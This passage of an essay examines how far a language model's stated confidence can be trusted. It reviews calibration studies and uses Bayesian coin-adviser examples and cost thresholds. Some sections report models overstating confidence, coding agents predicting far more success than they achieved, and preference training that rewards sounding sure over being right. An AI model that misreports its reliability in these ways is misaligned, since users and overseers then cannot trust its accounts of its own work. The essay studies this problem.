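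The reply justifies doubting some self-reports more than others, but not ignoring them all. Petruzella himself distinguishes reports of uncertainty from claims about conscious experience, and observes that researchers already take reports of uncertainty seriously. Someone can test "I am 95% sure" by counting how often answers given with that confidence are correct, without deciding whether the model feels anything. Without evidence that one phrase is more informative than the other, a user would be inconsistent if she treated a model's "I know" as a reason to believe it but dismissed its "I'm not sure" as empty words.

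### Confidence that is useful without self-knowledge

A speaker's confidence can help a hearer even if the speaker has no insight into his own reliability. Suppose an adviser who judges coins says "I know" whenever he has often seen the type in front of him. Familiar types make up 60% of the coins, and he is right about 90% of them, compared with 60% of the unfamiliar ones. He is therefore right 78% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when he says "I know". He doesn't need to detect any of his own mistakes, and anyone who knew which types he had often handled could predict his accuracy just as well.

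Language models may use similar shortcuts. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which models had to predict how strongly they would hold to a learned fact when the prompt contradicted it. A simple classifier that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better. The researchers suspect the classifier relied on properties such as how common the names were. Similarly, a model might be right more often when it expressed confidence simply because it was more confident about famous places than obscure ones, without any access to its internal states.

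An outsider may even learn more about a model's reliability by repeating a question than by asking how confident the model is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The two were about equally well calibrated, but agreement between answers had more than twice the resolution, meaning that it was much better at separating questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The overall comparison used somewhat different questions for each measure, and repeated answers take more computation than a single confidence rating. Still, a user who can ask several times may not need the model's own rating.

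Shortcuts like these can also fail without warning the speaker. Forgers may prefer to copy well-known coins because more people want to buy them. If the adviser's accuracy falls to 50% on familiar types but stays at 60% on the others, his "I know" will become a reason to trust him less, though he may feel as sure as before. Koriat (2008) found this reversal in answers to general-knowledge questions. When most people chose the same wrong answer, they were more confident than those who answered correctly.

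## How often language models are right when they say they are sure

Researchers can test a language model far more easily than a coin adviser. They can give it thousands of questions with known answers, ask how sure it is of each answer, and count how often it is right when it says it is sure. But developers release new models every few months, and nobody can test them on everything. A user with a new model or an unusual question therefore has to rely on tests of other models, or of the same model on other questions.

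The best-known optimistic result comes from Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models could predict which questions they would get right, using a measure called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The paper also used P(True), a method in which researchers show a model an answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model gives to the word "true".

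That probability comes from inside the model, but most users today see only what a chat model writes. Developers have also trained chat models further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. And people now ask models to do jobs with many steps, where a model has to judge whether a whole plan will work.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

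That nine-point gap combines question sets with very different results. Models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school admission test (LSAT), but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The same models could have appeared underconfident overall on a test with more reading questions and fewer logic problems.

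Small models can be much worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested open models with one to eight billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, the five main models answered only 16% to 29% of questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports a similar pattern in five models that answered 10,000 reasoning problems. Their accuracy varied considerably, but most of the average confidence figures were above 90%.

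### Predicting when people will die

The effect of difficulty is hard to isolate with ordinary questions, because logic problems and science trivia differ in many ways besides difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at which a 25-year-old American man will die and estimates how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth.

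Nobody needs to wait for the man to die, because government life tables give the answer as a probability. If the model guesses 78, the chance that it is within five years is the chance that he dies between 73 and 83. For a guess of k and a margin of r years, the researchers calculated

P(within r years) = sum of S(i)·q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

where S(i) is the chance that a man of his present age lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that he then dies at that age. They could make the question harder by narrowing the margin, and could check the model's confidence in each guess against the true probability.

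With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but they were right only 9.6% of the time. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and they were right 92.0% of the time. Their confidence fell when the margin was narrower, but not nearly enough to match their accuracy.

Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before they answer. The other six were ordinary chat models. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, with an average chance of being right of 54.2% for reasoning models and 52.8% for chat models. The best possible guesses would have had a 56.8% chance. But chat models' stated confidence averaged 66.5%, compared with 53.5% for reasoning models. When a question became 10 points harder, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in chat models and by less than 2 in reasoning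 models.

Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which averaged 53.1% when the true figure was 54.5%, so memorisation does not explain the whole advantage.

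The advantage may not extend to other kinds of question. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason improved the calibration of their stated confidence on reasoning problems. On factual questions, however, the reasoning models answered "I don't know" significantly less often, a drawback the researchers observed in small models. The difference makes some sense, since a model can check its working on a logic problem but can't use reasoning to work out a date it never learned.

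### Five models that scored worse than a guesser

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered each question three times and gave a probability that they were right.

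Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than someone would by picking one of the four options at random and always saying "25%". That strategy scores 0.1875, with a squared error of 0.5625 on the quarter of questions it gets right and 0.0625 on the rest. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, but one person's score shows very little about how people in general compare with models.

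A model can score worse than the guesser and still give useful confidence ratings. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, with a score of 0.191, but it answered 67% of the questions correctly. If it had said "67%" every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored worse, at about 0.220, so its confidence contained some useful information. The guesser scores well only because he is usually wrong and reports low confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, when saying "55%" every time would have given it a better score of about 0.247. Its users would have done better to rely on its average accuracy than on its stated confidence.

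High accuracy can also improve the score of a model whose confidence is uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. A model that accurate could report 83% confidence in every answer and still score about 0.143, better than eight of the fifteen models. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate, at 76%, but better calibrated. Its error was 0.059, compared with 0.115 for Gemini, on a version of ECE that does not depend on how the scorer groups the answers. A user might prefer Gemini for its accuracy, or Claude if they need to know which answers to check.

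### Training that rewards sounding sure

A model first learns to predict text. Developers then train this "base" model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this extra training on multiple-choice questions, first taking confidence from each model's internal probabilities. The training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points to ECE. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage or in words, the chat models were again worse calibrated than the base models.

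One likely cause of overconfidence is preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people, or a "reward model" that imitates them, rate highly. Jixuan Leng and others, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct.

If a rater gives one point for a correct answer and a fifth of a point for sounding sure, the model scores highest by sounding sure every time. It will then say "I know" equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, so the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the answer is correct. This can happen without anyone intending it, because raters may simply like clear answers.

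A different reward could discourage overconfidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and trainers deduct its squared error from its score, it loses 0.30 on average by saying "100%" and only 0.21 by saying "70%", so it does best by reporting the true probability. Zeng and colleagues found that some reward training did improve calibration. But users seldom know what a developer rewarded, so they can't tell from reward training alone whether a model will exaggerate its confidence.

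### Whose answer it is, and how the question is worded

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with an identically worded answer, presented as either the model's earlier reply or something the user had written. Across the six open models, confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answer seemed to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with a difference of 8 to 22 points.

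The researchers asked about each of the four options. Only one could be correct, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the answers seemed to come from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they seemed to come from the model.

Part of this bias has an innocent explanation, since it is reasonable to assume that a model's earlier answer had some basis. That assumption was wrong in the main test, because the researchers had inserted the answers. However, the bias also appeared on open-ended questions, including mathematics problems, where it averaged 10 to 20 points. A user can take advantage of the bias by pasting a model's answer into a new conversation as her own suggestion and asking how likely it is to be right.

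It may also have affected one of the tests by Michael and colleagues. They gave models ready-made answers, about 52% of them correct, and told the models that these were their own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average probability of 96% of being correct. It might have been less sure if the researchers had said that somebody else wrote them. OpenAI's o3, given the same instruction, gave an average of 54%, so the instruction does not mislead every model.

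The wording of a request can matter as much as the model. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave Mistral 7B the same questions in several wordings and asked how confident it was. It gave a usable number for fewer than 1% of its answers on two of the five question sets with one wording, but often gave one every time with others. They also found that faulty scoring can make a model look far less accurate than it is. When they asked models to reason before answering, a program that checked only the first character of each response marked most correct answers wrong. Accuracy appeared to fall by 72% to 88%, and a reader who compared it with the models' confidence would have blamed the models for the program's mistake.

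Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer. For five open models, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. The probability scored 0.57 when the researchers computed it after the bare question, but 0.76 when they computed it after the prompt that had produced the answer. The answers and their correctness were the same in both cases. Whether stated confidence appears to be the better or worse guide can therefore depend on which prompt researchers use to compute the probability.

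When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. This may be because stated confidence mostly reflects how hard a question seems. If so, it can help a user decide which of a model's answers to check, but not which of two answers to the same question to believe.

Asking a model about something other than its confidence may help. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on several questions, including how much effort the task had needed and how able they were to do it. For most models, one of these two ratings predicted failure better than confidence did. The best single rating for each model raised AUROC by about 7 to 10 points on average. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers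 picked the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, which a user can't do with an untested model. But effort was the best predictor often enough to be worth asking about, especially for reasoning tasks.

### Agents that predict their own success

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as finding a bug and writing the code to fix it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to three agents and asked other copies of the same models to estimate each agent's chance of success. After reading the finished code, the copies of GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% success on average, but only 35% of the agent's solutions worked. The copies of Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77%, and 22% worked. The copies of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61%, and 27% worked.

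Seeing more of the work did not clearly improve the models' estimates. In all three models, estimates made before the agent had written anything separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Finished code can look convincing and still be wrong. Estimates made partway through fell as the work went on. Claude's fell in 97% of cases, but by about as much when it was succeeding as when it was failing.

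The researchers then told the copies to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which made all three models less overconfident. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for code that worked and code that failed, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. Claude lowered its estimates by 16 points for code that failed and 8 points for code that worked. That would make its estimates better at distinguishing working code from failing code, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

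Asking several models did not solve the problem. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Their agreement added no evidence, like that of Goldman's guru and his followers. When the researchers asked them to look for bugs, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

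*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that when agents worked on long research tasks, early signs of uncertainty did not predict failure. Agents often abandon one line of search and start another, so early doubts may concern an approach unrelated to the final answer.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated as having at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, and the model worked on the other 87 for about three weeks. By its own estimates it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled 9.

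| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The probabilities were far too high, but they helped distinguish the conjectures the model settled from those it did not. Their AUROC was 0.71, and the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with those 17, without expecting most of them to be settled.

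The way the model chose its conjectures probably exaggerates its overconfidence. Anyone who picks the problems that look easiest will pick some that are harder than they look, so even someone whose estimates were unbiased over all open problems would be overconfident about the ones they picked. This seems unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points, particularly as the model had much more time than it had planned for. The researchers also checked the successes unusually strictly by having a computer verify every proof, although some proofs assume geometric facts that the software could not yet express.

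### What carries over to an untested model

Michael and colleagues' results show that applying a figure from one model or task to another can be badly misleading. The table gives each model's average stated confidence, followed by the share of its answers that were correct. For life expectancy, the second figure is the average true probability.

| Model | LSAT logic problems | SAT reading | Life expectancy |
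|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 81% / 42% | 84% / 98% | 53% / 54% |
| o3 | 82% / 97% | 76% / 98% | 54% / 54% |
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 79% / 93% | 60% / 55% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 67% / 29% | 68% / 88% | 80% / 53% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 were about equally confident on the logic problems, but o3 got more than twice as many right. Claude Haiku 3 got 29% of the logic problems and 88% of the reading questions right, though it was about equally confident on both. Someone who had tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 only on life expectancy would have thought it almost perfectly calibrated.

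An average over many models can be a poor guide to any one of them. On the logic problems, the 11 models had an average confidence of 84% and an average accuracy of 59%. But four of them were right on more than 95% of the problems and the other seven on less than 46%, so none was close to the average accuracy. A user who relied on these averages to judge a twelfth model would probably trust it far too much or far too little.

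On hard questions, the direction of the error is more predictable than its size. All seven models that did badly on the logic problems were overconfident, by 26 to 55 points. The small models on MMLU-Pro, the coding agents and the mathematical model were also far too confident on tasks they mostly failed. So if a user has good reason to think a question is hard for a model, she can expect the model to overstate its chance of being right. She can't tell from its stated confidence alone whether the question is hard for it. On easy questions, even the direction varies, since most models understate their accuracy but some overstate it.

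How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also varies. It did so moderately well for the open conjectures and for Kim and Kang's models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on recognising a young author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high number was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.

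Calibration may be improving. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared how well models from June and July 2026 could tell real photographs of faces from artificial ones. Most of the June models were overconfident, one of them by 29 points. The best July models were nearly calibrated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Their confidence also better distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, although they still made some mistakes with high confidence.

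But GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, from the same family, overestimated its chances of settling the conjectures by 51 points. The tasks were different, since judging a face takes one answer and settling a conjecture takes weeks of work. A user who had seen only the portrait results would have had no warning of this overconfidence.

A newer model can be worse calibrated than an older one, even on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the most recent models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, and it did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. Within a generation, larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company, so a user who switches to a newer but smaller model may get less reliable confidence. A new model may also have been trained with different rewards. And as models improve, people give them harder work, such as settling open conjectures, where overconfidence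 is usually greatest.

It is unclear whether developers' reports on models released since September 2026 include calibration figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, warns in a note added six days later that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Likewise, a good calibration score does not establish reliability across settings. A user can apply the score to her own question only if the test used similar questions, asked for confidence in a similar way, and covered the model she is using.

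## What weight to give when no calibration data exist

Often no test meets those conditions, because the model is new, the question is unusual, or the speaker is a person nobody has tested. The hearer usually still knows something about similar speakers, and she can calculate how much weight that knowledge supports, although a strict defender of the fourth view would give stated confidence no weight in these cases.

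### An adviser of unknown type

Suppose an adviser says "I know" about a coin, and the woman can't tell whether he is the sparing type or the confident type. She knows that the two types are equally common and that both judge 70% of coins correctly. As before, the sparing type says "I know" on 60% of his correct verdicts and 5% of his mistaken ones, while the confident type says it on 90% of his correct verdicts and 80% of his mistaken ones.

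A sparing adviser who says "I know" is right 97% of the time, and a confident one is right 72% of the time. The confident type says it twice as often, so if an adviser is equally likely to be either type, the 72% counts twice and the 97% once. That gives an adviser who says "I know" about an 80% chance of being right. A simple average of the two figures, about 84%, is too high because it ignores how often each type says it.

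Hearing his "I know" therefore raises her estimate of the chance that he is right about this coin. It also raises her estimate of the chance that he is the confident type, whose "I know" means little, from one half to two thirds.

The table shows how likely he is to be right after saying "I know" if the mix of advisers or the difficulty of the coins is different.

| Base accuracy | 9 in 10 advisers are sparing | Half are sparing | 1 in 10 are sparing |
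|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 43% | 34% |
| 70% | 92% | 80% | 74% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The claim adds almost nothing if most advisers are the confident type or if advisers are nearly always right. It is also stronger evidence of the adviser's type on the hard coins in the top row. A sparing adviser says "I know" about only 22% of those coins and a confident one about 83%, so hearing it makes the confident type almost four times as likely as the sparing one.

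In practice she would rarely know how common each type was. If she assumes even odds because she has no information, she is still making a claim about what advisers are like. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief face their own version of the reference class problem, so she still has to say whom she is comparing him with, even if she calls the 80% "subjective". If she knows nothing about the mix, she can defend only a range, from 72% to 97%. Even that range assumes that no adviser says "I know" more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

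### What to make of "95% sure"

A dealer offers a woman a silver coin for £800. It is worth £1,000 if genuine and nothing if forged. She sends photographs of it to a new language model, which replies that the coin is genuine and gives its confidence as 95%. Nobody has tested this model on coins. The coin figures in this example are invented.

She should start with base accuracy and ignore the 95% for now. Suppose five earlier models judged a total of 600 photographed coins, half of them forged, and were right about 420, or 70%.

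Those 600 answers are her reference class, but she could have chosen a broader or narrower one. The developer may advertise that the new model gets 92% on a general-knowledge exam, but most of those questions are easier. A narrower class is the 20 coins among the 600 that show the same emperor as hers. The models were right about 12 of them, or 60%, but with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. She should choose the class by features known to affect accuracy before she looks at the rates, because otherwise she may choose the rate she likes.

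Difficulty is the most important of these features, but the type of model and the obscurity of the subject also matter. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability in reasoning models but only 0.48 in other models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the share of arbitrary facts a model gets wrong after its first stage of training is at least about the share that appear only once in its training text. A question about a little-known mint therefore belongs with other questions about obscure facts.

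Next she corrects the stated confidence. Suppose the earlier models gave 300 of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 246 of those were right. She should then read the new model's "95%" as 82%. Grouping nearby values makes sense because models often round. In Michael's life-expectancy test, 91% of the confidence figures from chat models were multiples of five.

If the new model behaved like the earlier ones as a group, chance alone would leave the 82% uncertain by about four points either way. But the five models differed. Each gave 60 of the confident answers, and the worst got 39 right (65%) while the best got 55 right (92%), so the new model could be like either. The testers also used sharper photographs than hers, so she lowers her central estimate to 75% and widens the range to between 55% and 90%. This step is a judgment, since nobody has measured how much blurred photographs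 matter.

Experiments suggest she is right to be cautious. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked language models how likely another model's answers were to be correct, on eight kinds of task ranging from arithmetic to computer code. They worked out a correction for each model's confidence on one task and applied it to another. In the main test, with eight small models, a common correction called Platt scaling made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases. Using 16 checked answers from the new task reduced that share to 12%. With a simpler correction called temperature scaling, the 16 answers reduced it from 13% to 9%.

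Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task without checked answers from that task. A model's answers and confidence could look the same in two possible worlds, one where 25% of the answers are right and one where 75% are. Any single probability a hearer uses will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of those worlds. But she may still have good reason to think one world is more likely.

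Results from other studies differ on how far calibration carries over between subjects. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that calibration learned on mathematics transferred poorly to factual questions, and vice versa. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that information about confidence transferred between sets of questions that needed similar reasoning, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. By contrast, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained only on mathematics that became better calibrated on difficult factual questions. But a model can improve and still be overconfident, so she shouldn't apply error rates from mathematics to coins.

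Finally, she asks the model what its answer is based on and what could make it wrong. It replies that the coin matches a numbered entry in a catalogue, and that it would be wrong if the coin were a cast copy, which often has a seam around the edge. She finds the entry, which matches the coin, and sees no seam. Suppose the coin would pass both checks 90% of the time if the model's answer was right and 30% of the time if it was wrong. Passing then multiplies the odds by three, which raises her central estimate from 75% to 90% and her range to 79–96%. If either check had failed, her central estimate would have fallen to 30%.

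### How sure she needs to be

Whether 90% is enough depends on what she could lose. Let L be her loss if she acts on a wrong answer and G her gain if she acts on a right one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting pays on average if the probability that the answer is right is greater than

L / (L + G)

She would lose £800 on a forgery and gain £200 on a genuine coin, so her threshold is 80%. At 90% she should buy, and would gain £100 on average. If the dealer wanted £950, the threshold would be 95% and she should not buy, although the model would be just as likely to be right.

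She could also pay a laboratory to test the coin. If the test were perfect, she would buy the coin only if it was genuine, so she would have a 90% chance of gaining £200, or £180 on average. That is £80 more than she expects to gain by buying at £800 without the test, so she should order the test if it costs less than £80.

The threshold for acting on a claim is low when wrongly ignoring it would do much more harm than wrongly acting on it. Suppose a model says a mole looks cancerous, and seeing a doctor would cost £50 if the model is wrong and prevent harm worth £49,950 if it is right. The threshold is then 0.1%, so the user should go even if she thinks the model is usually wrong about moles.

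*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes using the same rule in tests of language models. The instructions would tell a model to answer only if it is more than, say, 80% confident, because a wrong answer loses four points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" scores zero. A user could put a similar instruction in her question, but the model may not follow it. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier attempt to train models to follow such targets left their rate of false answers largely unchanged, whatever target the user set. It is safer for her to ask for an answer with a confidence figure, correct that figure and apply the threshold herself.

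A hearer who uses the bottom of her range instead of the middle, to be cautious, may get the opposite result. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give an example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. A deliberately high estimate of the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate gave 5.3%, so caution about the test made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, if the model had called the coin a forgery, a woman who chose to assume the model was unreliable would have been more willing to buy the coin.

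### Asking "Are you sure?"

Asking a model the same question again may reveal a careless mistake. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. When the user asks again, it repeats 66 of the 70 right answers and 22 of the 30 wrong ones. Its repeated answers are right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for all its first answers. But if the 22 repeated mistakes come from something false in its training data, the model may repeat them every time, and asking ten more times would then leave the figure at 75%.

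Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 wrong answers to trivia questions that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept when asked again. Asking up to three more times corrected only two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do this. Models also often switched from right answers to plausible wrong ones that Tran suggested, so a model's agreement with a user's suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion is right.

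Pressing the model can even make its answers less accurate. Tran cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which this happened when models were asked "Are you sure?" and changed their answers. In his own tests, Qwen's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same. A user who saw the number fall might wrongly think the model had found a problem.

One of Tran's results suggests that giving a model the option of declining to answer is better than asking how confident it is. When he offered this option, the model still answered 38% of the questions it had persistently got right but only 6% of those it had persistently got wrong. If 70% of its persistent answers are right, about 94% of those it still gives when it can decline are right. The result comes from one small model, so the figure may not hold for others, but the option is easy to offer.

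An answer gains no support when other people or models simply repeat it, as when followers repeat their guru's views in Goldman's example. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that even two separate observations by one source are not independent if the hearer is unsure how reliable the source is.

A different kind of evidence is usually worth more than a repeated answer. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compare repeating a measurement with three alternatives: testing other consequences of the same hypothesis, finding theoretical support for the instrument's reliability, and calibrating it. The woman could measure the coin's silver content, find out how the model identifies forgeries, or test the model on coins a laboratory has already checked.

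### How many tests it takes

Suppose a user tests a model on questions with known answers, counts only the answers it gives with at least 90% confidence, and finds no mistakes. If the model's accuracy on such answers were 95%, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 correct answers in a row rule out an accuracy of 95% or less at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out an accuracy of 99% or less takes 299.

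Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to surgeons. If none of n patients has had a complication, the highest complication rate consistent with the results at the 95% level is about 3/n. For 59 patients, that is about 5.1%.

Even a model with 99% accuracy would fail this test about 45% of the time, by making at least one mistake in 59 answers. She could decide in advance to allow one mistake, but she would then need 93 answers. She can't keep testing until she gets 59 correct answers in a row, because a worse model would eventually do that too.

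The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent and that the test conditions match those in which she will use the model. The questions would not be independent if all 59 coins came from one hoard and the model recognised the hoard. Coins from famous museum collections would be a poor test, because the model may have seen their descriptions in training. The results would also be a poor guide if the developer has updated the model since the test, or if she sends it worse photographs than the test used.

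Fewer tests can still be very useful if she already knows something about the speaker. For example, the adviser of unknown type was twice as likely to be the confident type as the sparing type once he had said "I know". If she checks ten of his other confident verdicts and all are correct, there is about a 90% chance that he is the sparing type, and the probability that he is right about her coin rises from 80% to 94%. If she couldn't assume he was one of those two types, ten correct verdicts would not rule out 75% accuracy at the 95% confidence level.

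Winkler and colleagues give a medical example of the same effect. None of 167 patients reacted badly to a new dye used in X-ray scans. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, although the old dye's risk was only 0.15%. When they assumed beforehand that the new dye was probably about as safe as the old one, their upper limit fell to 0.11%. This large reduction comes from the assumption and would be misleading if the new dye worked differently.

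Laboratory tests on 59 coins at £30 each would cost £1,770, more than the woman's coin is worth. That expense would make sense for a dealer who planned to consult the model about thousands of coins, but the woman is buying only one and would do better to have it tested.

### How each view would object

Defenders of default trust could repeat Coady's point that nobody has time for so much checking. That is true, but the threshold spares the woman most of it. When a stranger tells her where the nearest café is, his base accuracy is high enough for her to set off, since she loses little if he is wrong. Moran might add that someone who works out the odds on a friend's word is not really taking the friend's word. That is a good reason not to treat friends this way, but it has less force for a language model, which may not be able to give its word. Coady would also be right that the woman took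 her figures for base accuracy on other people's word.

Fricker would object that the woman has learned about five other models and hardly anything about the one she asked. The last step partly answers this objection, because the catalogue entry and the coin's edge concern this answer alone. But Fricker is right that an estimate of 90% doesn't entitle the woman to tell a buyer that the coin is genuine. She can tell him what she checked and how likely she thinks the coin is to be genuine.

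The order in which she considers the evidence doesn't change the result if she counts each piece once, though Austin might object that she asks "How do you know?" only at the end. But some replies should make her start over. If the model admits that it could not open one of the photographs, she needs a different reference class, because the record of models that saw every photograph no longer applies.

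PCAST's objection would be the most serious. In her calculation, only the 70% and the 82% came from counting right and wrong answers. She guessed how much to allow for her photographs and how often a coin would pass the checks if the model was wrong, so her result is partly a guess too. She can still work out how wrong the guesses would have to be to change her decision. With a central estimate of 75% and a threshold of 80%, she should buy if the checks would expose at least a third of the model's wrong answers. She guessed that they would expose 70%, which leaves plenty of room for error, and she can ask a specialist whether a third is realistic. If he has no idea, she should pay for the laboratory test or keep her £800.
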